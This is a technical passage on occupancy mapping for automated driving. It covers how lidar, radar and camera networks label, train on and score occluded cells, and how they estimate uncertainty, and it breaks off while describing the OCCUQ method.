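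Software that assumes level ground can mistake a sloping road for an obstacle. The geometric rule that van Kempen and colleagues use for comparison treats reflections between 0.5 and 2 metres above the ground as obstacles. Under the level-ground assumption, a road that climbs by 5 percent enters this band 10 metres ahead and seems to hide whatever lies behind it. *Mapping LiDAR and Camera Measurements in a Dual Top-View Grid Representation* (2022) fits a smooth curved surface to the ground instead, and includes a hilly drive among its tests. Even with a correct ground surface, "free" only means that no obstacle was found. *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (2021) points out that an unoccupied cell is not necessarily drivable.

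Glass lets most of a pulse through, so the cells containing a bus shelter's glass wall get many passing rays and few echoes. Whether the wall appears on the map depends on how the software weighs the echoes against the passing rays. In Tian and colleagues' algorithm, a single echo marks a cell as occupied, however many rays pass through it. This keeps the glass on the map, but also turns a stray echo from a raindrop into an obstacle. Shiny surfaces can deflect a pulse, which then returns by a longer route and produces a point in the wrong place. Wirges and colleagues therefore delete points far below the estimated ground.

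Radar waves can pass under a car and return an echo from the next one. A rule that marks every cell behind the first echo as hidden would include the second car's cells, although the radar has measured them. Marking every cell before the second echo as free would erase the first car. Each sensor therefore needs its own ray model and its own record of which cells it could see.

A camera measures the direction of an object but not its distance, so the software has to estimate where each ray ends. In *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving*, even the best camera network was off by 1.42 metres on average. This error spans more than three 40-centimetre voxels and shifts the border between seen and hidden space by the same amount.

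### What different labels teach about hidden cells

Ray casting can mark the cells behind the van as hidden, but the network also needs labels to learn what such cells usually contain.

If the labels come from the same single scan as the input, cells 8 to 10 are labeled unknown in every example. The network can learn to imitate the ray rule, but it can't learn that vans have a far side or that the road usually continues behind them.

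Scans from several positions provide this information. Wirges and colleagues combine all scans from two seconds before to two seconds after the input. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers 28 metres in two seconds, which is enough to pass a parked van. A car waiting at a red light, however, records all four seconds of scans from the same spot, so the same strip stays hidden in every scan. *Accurate Training Data* avoids this by selecting scans by position, using up to 50 from within 20 metres of the input position. A radar network can also learn from such labels. In *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019), the network learns to complete cars from the L-shaped part that the sensor detects.

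The later scans show the strip behind the van at a slightly different time, so the label can be wrong because a pedestrian may have left or arrived by then. Wirges and colleagues assume a static world. When someone walks through a cell, some scans contain echoes from it and others contain rays passing through it, and Wirges and colleagues count this conflict as unknown. Tian and colleagues use the boxes annotators drew around moving objects to shift each object's points to where it was at the time of the input. Objects without a box, such as running animals, still leave a smear.

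A simulation can provide the exact position of every object at every moment, but Van Kempen and colleagues made their labels from a simulated lidar instead. They generated 10,000 training samples in a simulated town, using an ordinary 32-layer lidar for the input and a 3,000-layer lidar with the same field of view and the same occlusions for the labels. The labels are therefore much denser than the input, but contain little that the input could not in principle reveal. For example, the road behind a van stays unknown in the labels.

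They made an exception for vehicles. If at least 50 reflections in the input came from a vehicle, they marked all the cells it covered as occupied, including those on its far side. For the ray above, this would make cell 8 occupied and leave cells 9 and 10 unknown. The network can thus learn which hidden cells it can infer and which it can't.

On 100 simulated samples from another part of the town, the network's maps were consistently closer to the labels than the geometric rule's and had fewer unknown cells. The network did worse on real lidar data, but van Kempen and colleagues show two real scenes and give no error figures, so the size of the drop is unclear. All 10,000 training samples came from ten drives through the same streets with different traffic each time, so they had little variety in buildings and road layouts. Van Kempen and colleagues recommend using more diverse scenes.

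In a newer approach, *PanoBench* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotated vehicle or pedestrian in real recordings a complete 3D shape, which a generative model produces from photographs. An object without good photographs gets the shape of a similar object from the same category. The hidden half of a vehicle then has a label, but that label is another network's prediction and may be least accurate for unusual vehicles. For example, a carnival float labelled as a truck could get the shape of an ordinary truck.

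### Unseen and contradictory voxels

Labels built from many scans have to deal with voxels where the measurements disagree. For *Accurate Training Data*, Kälble and colleagues (2024) count two things in each voxel. The reflections r are the echoes that came from it. The transmissions q are the echoes from farther away in the same direction, because those pulses must have passed through it. After averaging both counts over the scans, they compute

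a = p_FN^q and b = p_FP^r

belief in occupied = a(1 − b)

belief in free = b(1 − a)

unknown mass = 1 − a(1 − b) − b(1 − a)

The constants describe how often the sensor misses an obstacle (p_FN) and how often it reports one that isn't there (p_FP). For voxels of 40 centimetres, a small search gave the best results with p_FN = 0.9 and p_FP = 0.1. Four voxels with invented counts show how the formula works:

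| Voxel | r | q | Occupied | Free | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the van | 3 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Open road | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge of the hedge | 3 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.984 |

A voxel counts as occupied if the belief that it is occupied exceeds the belief that it is free, that is, when a is larger than b. With these constants, one reflection outweighs up to 21 transmissions. A single raindrop no longer creates an obstacle in a voxel that hundreds of pulses crossed, but a glass wall that reflects one pulse in fifty is marked as free space.

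The hedge and the space behind the van have almost the same unknown mass here, but the evidential network described earlier gave the hedge only 0.1. "Unknown mass" therefore means something different in the two systems. *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2020) notes that conflict in an evidential map can indicate moving objects. The three masses in this formula don't show conflict separately, so they can't be used that way.

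An engineer can recover the distinction from the two counts, because the unknown mass is the sum of two products:

unknown mass = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The product a·b is large when there are few measurements of either kind, and (1 − a)(1 − b) is large when there are many of both. Behind the van, a·b is 1 and (1 − a)(1 − b) is 0, while at the hedge they are 0.00001 and 0.984. Only one of the two products needs to be stored next to the masses.

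Kälble and colleagues tested their labels by casting each lidar ray into the finished map and comparing the distance to the first occupied voxel with the measured distance. On nuScenes, a public driving data set, the average error was 1.80 metres for the *Occ3D* labels and 1.25 metres for theirs. On Waymo's public data, the error fell from 3.23 to 1.51 metres. Retraining a camera network on the new labels reduced its error from 1.89 to 1.44 metres, or to 1.42 metres when the network also predicted the unknown mass.

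These gains are large, but they concern visible surfaces, because the test uses the same kind of lidar measurements as the labels and stops at the first occupied voxel on each ray. In training, Kälble and colleagues also multiply each voxel's error by one minus its unknown mass. The voxel behind the van gets a weight of 0 and the hedge a weight of 0.016, so the network learns almost nothing from either. This weighting accounts for part of the gain, since the two errors were 1.70 and 1.55 metres without it.

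*EvOcc* (Kälble, Wirges and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to labels that also give each object's class. It reports improvements of at least 15.8 percent for the labels and 5.5 percent for the trained network, on a score that also uses rays.

### What benchmarks leave out

*Occ3D* comes with two visibility masks, which list the voxels that count as observed. The lidar mask includes every voxel that a pulse reached at any point in the combined scans. The camera mask includes only voxels the cameras could see at the moment of the input. Tian and colleagues score a network only on voxels that appear in both masks, because they do not want it to estimate invisible regions. The road behind the van therefore does not count toward the score, even if the lidar measured it a second later.

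Many researchers also apply the camera mask in training, and *FMOcc* (2025) still compares methods trained with and without it separately. *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained with the mask, which had no labels behind the first surface, filled that space with copies of the surface. This made walls thick and the road thicker and higher than it was.

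The usual score, intersection over union (IoU), hardly penalises a network for filling the cells behind a surface. IoU is the number of cells occupied in both the prediction and the label, divided by the number occupied in either. On the ray to the van, the label marks cell 7 as occupied, and the mask limits scoring to cells 1 to 7. Suppose a network places the van one cell too close and fills everything behind it, so that cells 6 to 10 are occupied. Of these, only cells 6 and 7 are scored, so the IoU is 1/2. A network that makes the same distance error but predicts a thin surface in cell 6 scores 0.

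Training with the mask raised the mean IoU of BEVFormer, a camera network, from 23.7 to 39.2 percent. Liu and colleagues also scored networks by the distance at which rays hit the first occupied voxel. On this measure, training with the mask lowered BEVFormer's score by one point and that of FB-Occ, another camera network, from 35.6 to 33.5. They cast the rays from eight positions along the car's path, so some rays reach behind objects that block the current view.

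In Tian and colleagues' published algorithm, every voxel starts with the state "not observed" and the class label "free", and keeps both if no pulse reaches it. A network trained on the class labels without masking out the unobserved voxels learns that unmeasured space is free. Liu and colleagues also note that some unscanned areas are labeled "free", which leaves holes in objects.

*PanoBench* uses a broader mask. If any part of a vehicle was visible in the last few frames, the whole vehicle is scored, including parts that are hidden now. Vehicles also don't block the view of the road in this mask, so the road behind them is scored too. Feng, Guo and colleagues want to reward networks that retain earlier observations and fill in what is hidden, and they argue that single-frame masks reduce the task to estimating depth. Because their mask marks where a network is scored, it isn't a suitable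 record of what the cameras could see.

### Hidden cells without labels

Whether a cell is hidden in the input and whether it has a label are separate facts, and all four combinations occur:

| | Some scan provides a label | No scan provides a label |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the input | The near side of the van | A matt black car that returns no echoes |
| Hidden in the input | The road behind the van, measured after the car has passed it | A yard behind a high wall |

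An *Occ3D*-style mask keeps only the near side of the van and merges the other three. A set of recordings may then contain thousands of parked vans but not one usable label for the road behind them. That road is occluded, and the network also has no training examples of it, so the two causes of uncertainty are mixed before training starts. Recording more vans with the same mask won't separate them.

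The entropy split from the previous section can then fail in different ways. If training doesn't constrain the networks' outputs behind the van, an ensemble may disagree there. The high mutual information would look like a reason to collect more data, but the mask would discard that data too. The networks might instead all fill the space with copies of the van's surface, as Liu and colleagues observed in single networks, and show little uncertainty of any kind. Training on the default label "free" is more dangerous, because the networks might then all agree that the strip behind the van is empty.

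An experiment by Wirges and colleagues shows a milder form of this problem. They trained one network with equal weight on all cells and another with less weight on cells with uncertain labels. The second network predicted about 8 percent less unknown mass than the labels contained, and its score for wrongly predicting free space was almost twice as high as the first network's.

An engineer can keep hidden cells distinct from unlabeled ones by storing two entries for every cell in every training frame, one for whether the sensors could see it in the input and one for whether any scan provides a label. *Behind the Scenes* (2023) does this for its tests, taking occupancy from 20 lidar scans and visibility from the scan recorded with the input image. The engineer can then use the visibility entry to score hidden cells separately instead of removing them, as *Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular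 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) does with its masks.

With both entries in place, the engineer can count the labeled hidden cells separately for parked vans, junctions and other common situations. If the count for parked vans is close to zero, relabeling the existing recordings with scans from further along the street is cheaper than recording more vans.

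## Training the network to answer for hidden cells

Software can mark hidden cells in lidar data by ray casting, which needs no training. This is harder with radar and cameras. A radar scan shows little returned power both on open road and behind a bus, so a rule applied to one cell at a time can't tell the two apart. A camera network has to estimate distances before it can trace a ray. Engineers therefore often train the network itself to recognise hidden cells. Its output for those cells depends on how the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, treats cells that were out of view when the sensors recorded the input.

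| Treatment of hidden cells in training | Intended output for the road behind the van |
|---|---|
| The loss leaves them out | None, so the output is arbitrary |
| "Unknown" is a third class next to free and occupied | A probability near 1 for "unknown" |
| The loss pulls them toward a fixed, uncertain prediction | A probability of 0.5 with a wide spread |
| The loss trains an unknown mass | No evidence, so an unknown mass of 1 |
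| The network generates several complete maps | Empty road in most maps, a pedestrian in a few |

### Leaving hidden cells out

*Fast Occupancy Network* (2024) computes its loss only on visible voxels, because labels would be unreliable in places the sensors cannot observe, such as the inside of a house. Masked training thickens the road surface, but Liu and colleagues found that it improves the detection of most foreground objects, such as buses and bicycles. They think it helps because it removes voxels that no scan had reached, whose labels were ambiguous. *FMOcc* acknowledges that the mask helps learning but trains without it, warning that the network may otherwise ignore everything beyond the visible region.

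A second loss can correct the thick surfaces that masked training produces. *Fast-Slow Evolutionary Occupancy Prediction via Controlled Dynamics* (2026) adds one for the place where each ray ends. If p_i is the predicted probability that cell i on a ray is occupied, the probability that the ray ends there is

q_i = p_i × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(i−1))

The loss is −ln of the sum of q_i over a small window around the true surface. On the ray to the van from the previous section, the surface is in cell 7. Suppose the window contains only that cell. A network that outputs 0.01 for cells 1 to 6 and 0.9 for cell 7 has q_7 = 0.99⁶ × 0.9 ≈ 0.85 and a loss of 0.17. If it also outputs 0.9 for cell 6, q_7 falls to 0.086 and the loss rises to 2.5. The loss therefore discourages the network from placing the surface too close. But cells 8 to 10 do not appear in q_7, so the network can output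 anything behind the van without changing the loss.

Leaving hidden cells out of training is reasonable if other software identifies those cells and discards the network's output for them. Without such software, the map contains arbitrary values that look like predictions.

### "Unknown" as a third class

The network can instead classify each cell as free, occupied or unknown. A softmax function converts its three scores into probabilities that sum to one. Bauer and colleagues describe an earlier radar network by Sless and colleagues that works this way and was trained on labels from lidar.

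The probability of "unknown" then estimates how often cells with similar input had that label. If the labels come from a single lidar scan, it is roughly the probability that the lidar could not see the cell. If they come from many scans, it is the probability that no scan reached the cell. Labels made from many scans may nearly always mark the road behind a parked van as free, even though the van hid that road from the sensors in each input.

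The three probabilities sum to one, so an "unknown" probability of 0.99 leaves only 0.01 for the other two classes. The network therefore can't represent both that a cell is almost certainly hidden and that such cells hold a pedestrian in 2 percent of cases. A third class suits a visibility map with labels from single scans, but it lets the network represent little of what the recordings show about hidden places.

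### Pulling hidden cells toward a fixed uncertainty

Weston and colleagues designed their radar network to handle hidden cells that have no labels. They recorded five hours of city driving with a radar and two lidars, and used the lidar echoes to label about 78,000 radar scans for training. Each map covers 180 by 180 metres in cells 30 centimetres wide. In each direction, cells before the first lidar echo count as free, cells with an echo as occupied, and cells behind the last echo as unobserved. Other cells between the first and last echo count as partly observed, as do all cells in directions without an echo.

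For each cell the network outputs a score μ and a standard deviation γ. Together they describe a normal distribution over the log-odds of occupancy. Averaging the probability over this distribution gives approximately

p = sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πγ²/8)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A larger γ moves the probability p toward 0.5. With μ = 2, p falls from 0.88 at γ = 0.3 to 0.72 at γ = 3.

The loss treats the three groups of cells differently:

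- In observed cells, it is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged over random draws from the normal distribution.
- In unobserved cells, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This equals ½(μ² + γ² − 1 − ln γ²).
- In partly observed cells, there is no loss.

The divergence is zero only if μ = 0 and γ = 1. If the network outputs μ = 2 and γ = 0.3 behind the van, the loss there is 2.75, even though the cell has no label. So training moves the prediction for hidden cells to p = 0.5.

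Training with the loss of Weston and colleagues pushes γ toward 1 in unobserved cells and toward 0 in every observed cell, even where the labels contradict each other. γ therefore has a narrower meaning than the name they give it, aleatoric uncertainty. The push toward 0 comes from the cross-entropy, which curves upward when plotted against the log-odds, so spreading the log-odds around μ always increases its average. For example, if a cell at the edge of the hedge is labelled free in half of all similar scans and occupied in the other half, then with μ = 0 the average loss is 0.69 nats for γ = 0 and 0.81 nats for γ = 1.

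If similar radar returns come from both observed and unobserved cells, γ settles between the values it would take for each kind alone. With evenly split labels and equal weight on both parts of the loss, γ is about 0.2 if 1 percent of these cells were unobserved, 0.6 if 10 percent were, and 0.9 if half were. In effect, γ estimates the likelihood that the cell was hidden from the lidar. This differs from the learned noise of Kendall and Gal, which rises with the size of the prediction error.

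The published examples fit this reading. Weston and colleagues marked cells as known if γ was below a threshold. As they raised the threshold, cells with strong radar returns became known first, then the space in front of them, then partly hidden space, and finally fully hidden space. They show this in images but do not report how often γ identifies a hidden cell correctly. Their main scores cover only observed cells, where the network reached an IoU of 0.35 for occupied space, compared with 0.24 for the best conventional filter.

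In tests of different label weights relative to the prior, a network trained with a very high weight predicted that all cells with weak returns were free, including those behind obstacles. An engineer who chooses the weight by the IoU in observed cells may miss this, because that score excludes hidden cells. It helps to also check the network's outputs in cells known to be hidden.

A fixed prior is a cautious choice when hidden cells have no labels. The engineer sets it to 0.5 rather than estimating it from data. If later scans of the street provide labels for the road behind parked vans, this loss does not use them, and the output stays at 0.5 even if only 2 percent of such places hold a pedestrian.

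### The plaster dragon under this loss

Weston and colleagues write that the network reverts to the prior without a training signal. This holds for hidden cells in the training scans, because the divergence term in the loss applies to them. But the loss does not apply to kinds of scene that are missing from the training scans, such as the carnival float in full view.

The network's output for the dragon is therefore an extrapolation. If the plaster reflects radar much like the side of a van, the network may output a high μ and a γ near 0, which looks like a confident and well-founded detection. If the plaster reflects weakly, the returns may resemble those from behind a bus, and γ may be near 1. The vehicle would then treat the dragon as a hidden area, although nothing blocks the view. Weston and colleagues tested the network on the same kind of city driving it was trained on, so their results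 do not show which outcome is more likely.

A stronger prior would not solve this. It changes the outputs in cells that the lidar could not see during training, and nothing in the loss links the dragon to those cells.

### Conflict in place of missing evidence

An evidential network has a built-in output for missing evidence, but training can still give the wrong result. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation*, a 2019 study by Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, shows how. Their car had a radar at each corner, and they trained the network on 28,843 images of the radar detections, with labels from maps built from many lidar scans.

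With the evidence e and the total S from the first section, the predicted probability of each state is p = (e + 1)/S. If t is the target probability, the expected squared error is

loss = Σ [ (t − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1) ]

where the sum runs over the two states. The first term measures how far the prediction is from the target. The second is the variance of the prediction, which shrinks as the evidence grows.

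The paper and its 2020 follow-up both print the two terms as a product, but the integral they start from evaluates to a sum. With the product, a network could bring its loss close to zero by increasing its evidence for the wrong state, so the formula is probably a misprint. Implementations should use the sum.

For hidden cells, the obvious target is 0.5 for each state. With equal evidence for both states, p is exactly 0.5 and the first term vanishes. What remains is 0.5/(S + 1), which keeps falling as the evidence grows:

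| Evidence for free and for occupied | Unknown mass | Loss with target 0.5/0.5 | Loss with target "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.81 |
| 99 and 99 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

The network could recognise occluded areas with high certainty, so it learned to output a lot of evidence for both states there. As a result, the road behind the van looks like the edge of the hedge on the map. Real labels would have a similar effect. If half of the hidden parking bays in the training data held a car, the loss would be lowest when the network output large and equal amounts of evidence for both states.

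To fix this, the researchers replaced the target probabilities with target belief masses b and added a term for the predicted unknown mass u:

loss = Σ [ (b − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1) ] × (b(free) + b(occupied)) + (1 − u)² × b(unknown)

This is their changed loss, written with the sum. For a cell with the target "unknown", b(free) and b(occupied) are 0, so only (1 − u)² remains. This term is smallest when the network outputs no evidence, as the last column of the table shows. For the other targets, the added term is zero and the loss works as before. Contradictory labels keep the target of 0.5 for each state, so the network can still learn to indicate conflict.

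### What the evidential network gained and lost

The researchers compared this network with a softmax network that had "unknown" as a third class. The table gives the percentage of cells for which free, occupied or unknown had the largest value, with conflict counted separately:

| Cells | Network | Free | Occupied | Unknown | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, free | Softmax | 32 | 32 | 36 | 45 |
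| Hidden, free | Evidential | 10 | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| Hidden, occupied | Softmax | 14 | 53 | 33 | 35 |
| Hidden, occupied | Evidential | 3 | 4 | 93 | 0 |
| Visible, free | Softmax | 76 | 16 | 8 | 19 |
| Visible, free | Evidential | 64 | 3 | 33 | 1 |
| Visible, occupied | Softmax | 17 | 71 | 12 | 19 |
| Visible, occupied | Evidential | 8 | 20 | 72 | 0 |

For hidden cells that were free, the evidential network output "unknown" in 89 percent of cases and the softmax network in 36 percent. Conflict occurred in 0 percent of cases for the evidential network and 45 percent for the softmax network. When the softmax network output either "occupied" or "free" for these cells, it output each equally often.

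By the printed definition, a cell is in conflict if its beliefs in free and occupied differ by at most 0.2. This includes cells with an unknown mass of 1, because both beliefs are then 0. The evidential network had 89 percent unknown and no conflict, which is impossible under that definition, so the count must leave out cells where the unknown mass dominates. Reusing the measure requires adding this condition.

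The "hidden, free" cells have the label "free" because another lidar scan reached them. An "unknown" output for one of these cells therefore counts as wrong, though it is sensible for a vehicle that can't see the cell. The comparison also leaves the effect of the changed loss unclear, because the two networks differ in their outputs as well as their losses, and the researchers give no figures for an evidential network trained with 0.5/0.5 targets.

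Because of its caution, the evidential network detected only 20 percent of the occupied cells visible to the sensors, compared with 71 percent for the softmax network. But it mistook fewer of them for free space, 8 percent compared with 17 percent.

In 2020, Bauer and colleagues changed the loss again to deal with unequal numbers of free, occupied and unknown cells. They averaged it separately over each type and added the three averages. If a map has 10,000 unknown cells and 100 occupied ones, each occupied cell counts 100 times as much as an unknown one. They scored finished maps rather than single predictions, so it's unclear how much this change raised the 20 percent.

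An explicit unknown mass is a good choice when later software works with belief masses and wrongly marking a cell as free is much worse than a missed detection. Kälble and colleagues later applied the idea to camera networks in *EvOcc*, with a loss that models both unobserved space and contradictory measurements.

### Reading a learned unknown mass

A network trained with the changed loss needs many training examples of the space behind vans to output an unknown mass near 1 there. That high value reflects confident recognition of occlusion, and the road behind the van may be one of the most familiar places on the map. The unknown mass of such a network therefore does not indicate whether it has learned a given kind of scene.

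The unknown mass can be close to 0 for the visible dragon, for example if its radar detections look like those from a lorry. A low unknown mass therefore does not show that the scene is familiar. The next section examines whether the total evidence can be made into a measure of model ignorance.

A high unknown mass does not show that a cell is hidden. In the 2019 results, the network output "unknown" for 93 percent of hidden occupied cells but also for 72 percent of visible ones. Sparse radar data may be part of the reason, since each radar reported at most 64 objects. Some cells may have been visible to the lidar that supplied the labels but produced no radar detection.

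A network trained to predict the unknown mass in the labels from *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* can't distinguish the road behind the van from the edge of the hedge, because the labels give both nearly the same value.

The 2019 study also tried to include model ignorance in the same output. The researchers ran the network many times with dropout, sorted the evidence values for each cell, and used a low value, such as the 10th smallest of 100, instead of the average. If the runs disagree, this value is small and the unknown mass rises. This version output "unknown" for 97 percent of hidden free cells and all hidden occupied cells, but also for 95 percent of visible occupied cells. A vehicle that receives only the final mass can't tell whether the runs disagreed or all agreed that the cell was hidden. Storing the average evidence and the disagreement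 separately would preserve that information and would take little extra work, because the runs already produce both.

### Generating several completions

The methods described so far predict each cell separately, but hidden cells often depend on each other. For example, a parked car might cover eight cells of a bay hidden behind a van. If half of such bays are full, each of those cells has a 50 percent probability of being occupied. The probability that the whole bay is empty is also 50 percent, but software that treats the cells as independent computes it as 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent.

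A generative model can represent this by producing several complete maps, some with the whole car and some without it. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a scene step by step, guided by the camera images. The model learns which voxels tend to occur together and uses this to fill in hidden regions. Its maps contain complete road surfaces where the lidar-based labels have holes. The filled-in parts look plausible, but the labels can't confirm that they are right.

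Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Bird's Eye View Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, use a conditional variational autoencoder for maps seen from above. The method works as follows:

1. One network combines the camera images into a description x of the scene.
2. A second network turns x into a probability distribution over a short code z, which stands for details that the images leave open.
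3. A series of four transformations, called a normalizing flow, gives this distribution a more complex shape.
4. The system draws 30 codes, and a decoder turns each one into a complete map.
5. An attention module weights the 30 maps and merges them into one.

During training, another network receives the true map as well as the images and computes a distribution over the codes that fit that map. The loss moves the distribution predicted from the images alone closer to this one. In a vehicle, only the image-only network runs.

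On nuScenes, the score rose from 40.2 percent IoU with one sample to 41.3 with 30, and more samples did not improve it. Weighted merging also worked better than plain averaging, reaching 56.8 percent compared with 53.6 for vehicles in a simulated data set. The whole system runs at 19 frames per second.

Shi and colleagues want one accurate map, so they do not report how much the 30 maps differ, though that spread is the most useful part for hidden cells. Merging is meant to reduce the influence of samples that look wrong, which could include one showing a rare pedestrian. Before merging the maps, an engineer interested in hidden dangers should count how many show each cell as occupied.

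Thirty samples are also few for rare events. If 2 percent of the completions should show a pedestrian behind the van, the chance that none of the 30 does is 55 percent. Reducing this chance to 5 percent takes about 150 samples, assuming the model generates pedestrians at the right rate. Shi and colleagues note that models of this type often lack diversity, and IoU does not measure whether the rate is right.

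### Spread within one model and disagreement between models

When the entropy split is applied to the 30 maps as if they were the outputs of an ensemble, high mutual information does not necessarily indicate missing training data. Suppose a generative model has learned from a very large number of parking bays that half are full. Fifteen of its maps give a cell in the hidden bay a probability of 0.99, and fifteen give it 0.01. The average is 0.5, and the predictive entropy is 0.693 nats. The average entropy of the single maps is only 0.056 nats, which leaves 0.637 nats of mutual information.

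In an ensemble, such a high value would indicate model uncertainty. Here, all 30 maps come from the same network with the same weights, and only the code z differs. The 0.637 nats measure how much the code determines the cell's state. This uncertainty reflects the two possible contents of the bay, and more training data would not reduce it. Jagtap and colleagues also draw several predictions from one system, but they sample different network weights, so their samples represent different models.

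To measure disagreement, an engineer has to train several generative models and compare the shares of maps in which each one fills the cell. The total then has three parts:

predictive entropy = average entropy of single maps + spread between maps of the same model + disagreement between models

The first two parts add up to the average entropy of the models' predictions. If five models each fill the hidden bay in half of their maps, the third part is 0. Behind the dragon, the share of filled maps might vary between models as much as the ensemble's outputs did in the earlier example, and the third part would again be about 0.10 nats. At 30 maps per model, the five models have to generate 150 maps for every frame, and chance differences between the samples make the models seem to disagree slightly more than they do.

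A single generative model may also fill the space around the dragon with ordinary street scenes in every sample, because it has learned no others. A small spread among the samples therefore doesn't mean that the scene is familiar. Generating completions is worthwhile when planning depends on which hidden cells belong together and the training data include labels for hidden places.

### Ambiguity and depth error in camera networks

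Camera networks also make errors in distance, which can make a visible cell seem hidden. Suppose the network estimates that the van's surface is 6.5 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the error is normally distributed, there is a 69 percent chance that the surface is closer than 7 metres and hides the cell between 7 and 8 metres. Visibility is then a probability, which a strict mask doesn't show. *Α-OCC* uses a component called Depth-UP to carry this uncertainty through to the occupancy prediction. The paper reports improvements of up to 11.58 percent in predicted geometry and up to 12.95 percent in labeling the voxels.

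*VoxSAOR*, published in November 2026, instead trains a network to be robust to the ambiguity that occlusion and depth errors cause. Duan and colleagues first give each labeled voxel a consistency score, which is the weighted share of its 26 neighbours in the same class. The six neighbours that share a face have a weight of 1, the twelve that share only an edge 0.1, and the eight that share only a corner 0.3. Low-scoring voxels count as ambiguous and high-scoring ones as stable.

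For each class, the method pairs a few ambiguous voxels with the nearest stable ones and computes the differences between their internal features. It fits a normal distribution to these differences to describe how the features of that class vary. During training, the method adds small random shifts drawn from this distribution to the features, and two output branches learn to predict the correct class under shifts of different strengths. In use, the system adds no shifts and averages the two branches' probabilities.

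This improved the mean IoU of three existing networks by 0.24 to 0.71 points on the SemanticKITTI validation set. It also improved calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The average mismatch fell from 0.221 to 0.197 for one network, but only from 0.1626 to 0.1621 for another.

Despite these results, *VoxSAOR* does not detect hidden cells, because its consistency score depends on class boundaries rather than on lines of sight. For example, a voxel in the middle of a road one voxel thick shares a face with four neighbours of its class and an edge with four more, so its score is 4.4/9.6 ≈ 0.46 whether or not a van hides it. Duan and colleagues say they do not try to isolate the exact aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Their uncertainty maps show one minus the highest class probability, which combines all causes of uncertainty. They measure calibration separately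 for empty and non-empty voxels but not for visible and hidden ones, so the improvement could come entirely from visible surfaces.

An engineer might choose *VoxSAOR* to make the class predictions of an existing camera network more robust. The network would still need a separate output for visibility and a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The two branches in *VoxSAOR* can't provide that estimate because they share most of the network and are deliberately trained on different inputs.

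### Combining the losses

The treatments can be combined, because each cell in the training data can have its own loss. The two entries recommended in the previous section, for visibility and for labels, are enough to choose it:

- If any scan provides a label, the occupancy output learns from it, even in hidden cells. Behind parked vans, this lets the network learn the 2 percent.
- If no scan provides a label, the occupancy output gets a weak pull toward 0.5 or no loss at all.
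- A separate visibility output learns from the visibility entry in every cell.

The visibility output is separate from the probabilities of free and occupied, so it does not have to sum to 1 with them as a third class would. For the strip behind the van, the network can output a 3 percent chance that it is visible and a 2 percent chance that it is occupied. The occupancy figure still depends on where the recording cars went, because hidden places get labels only if a car later drives past them. Streets where the cars stopped or turned around contribute fewer labels, so the engineer should check occupancy figures for those streets separately.

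## Estimating what the network has not learned

A network trained with these losses can output the probability that a cell is hidden and the probability that it is occupied. Neither probability shows whether the training data contained similar scenes. Engineers mainly estimate that in four ways: disagreement within an ensemble, variation under dropout, the total evidence of an evidential network, and feature density, which measures how common the network's internal description of a place was in training. These methods require very different amounts of computation, and under some conditions occlusion alone can make a cell look unfamiliar by any of them.

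### Disagreement between predictions

For both ensembles and dropout, a cell's score is the mutual information or variance described earlier. An ensemble's training, memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of networks. Dropout requires training and storing only one network, but each run takes about as long as running one ensemble member.

The size of the dropout variation depends partly on a setting. Suppose a cell's log-odds of 5 are the sum of 100 contributions of 0.05 each. Each run drops every contribution with probability r and divides the remaining ones by 1 − r, so that the average stays at 5. The variance of the log-odds is then

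variance = r / (1 − r) × (sum of the squared contributions)

The squared contributions add up to 0.25. With the same network and training data, the standard deviation is 0.17 at a dropout rate of r = 0.1 and 0.5 at r = 0.5. A threshold for "unfamiliar" is therefore valid only at the dropout rate for which the engineer set it.

Hidden cells can look unfamiliar by either method because their probabilities are often close to 0.5. If the log-odds vary between predictions with a small standard deviation σ around an average probability p, the mutual information is approximately

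I ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · σ²

For σ = 0.5, this gives 0.031 nats for the hidden parking bay with p = 0.5 and 0.001 nats for open road with p = 0.01. The bay scores 25 times as high, even though the log-odds vary equally in both cells. The parking-bay count from the earlier section avoids this problem because its mutual information is about 1/(2n) after n bays, whatever share of them is occupied. Random starting weights and dropout don't guarantee this, so an engineer should check the threshold on familiar hidden cells as well as familiar visible ones.

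### Distance from the training features

*OCCUQ* estimates model ignorance from a single run of one network. It works as follows:

1. SurroundOcc, an existing network, converts six camera images into a feature vector (a list of numbers) for each of 640,000 voxels half a metre wide.
2. A new prediction head with five layers turns these features into classes. Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and shortcut connections carry the input past each block of layers so that differences survive.
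3. After training, the network runs once over the training set. The engineer collects up to 200 million feature vectors per class from the head and fits one Gaussian, a mean and a covariance matrix, to each of the 17 classes.
4. In use, the familiarity score of a voxel with features z is its log-likelihood, ln Σ π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k), where π_k is the weight of class k and N is its Gaussian. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

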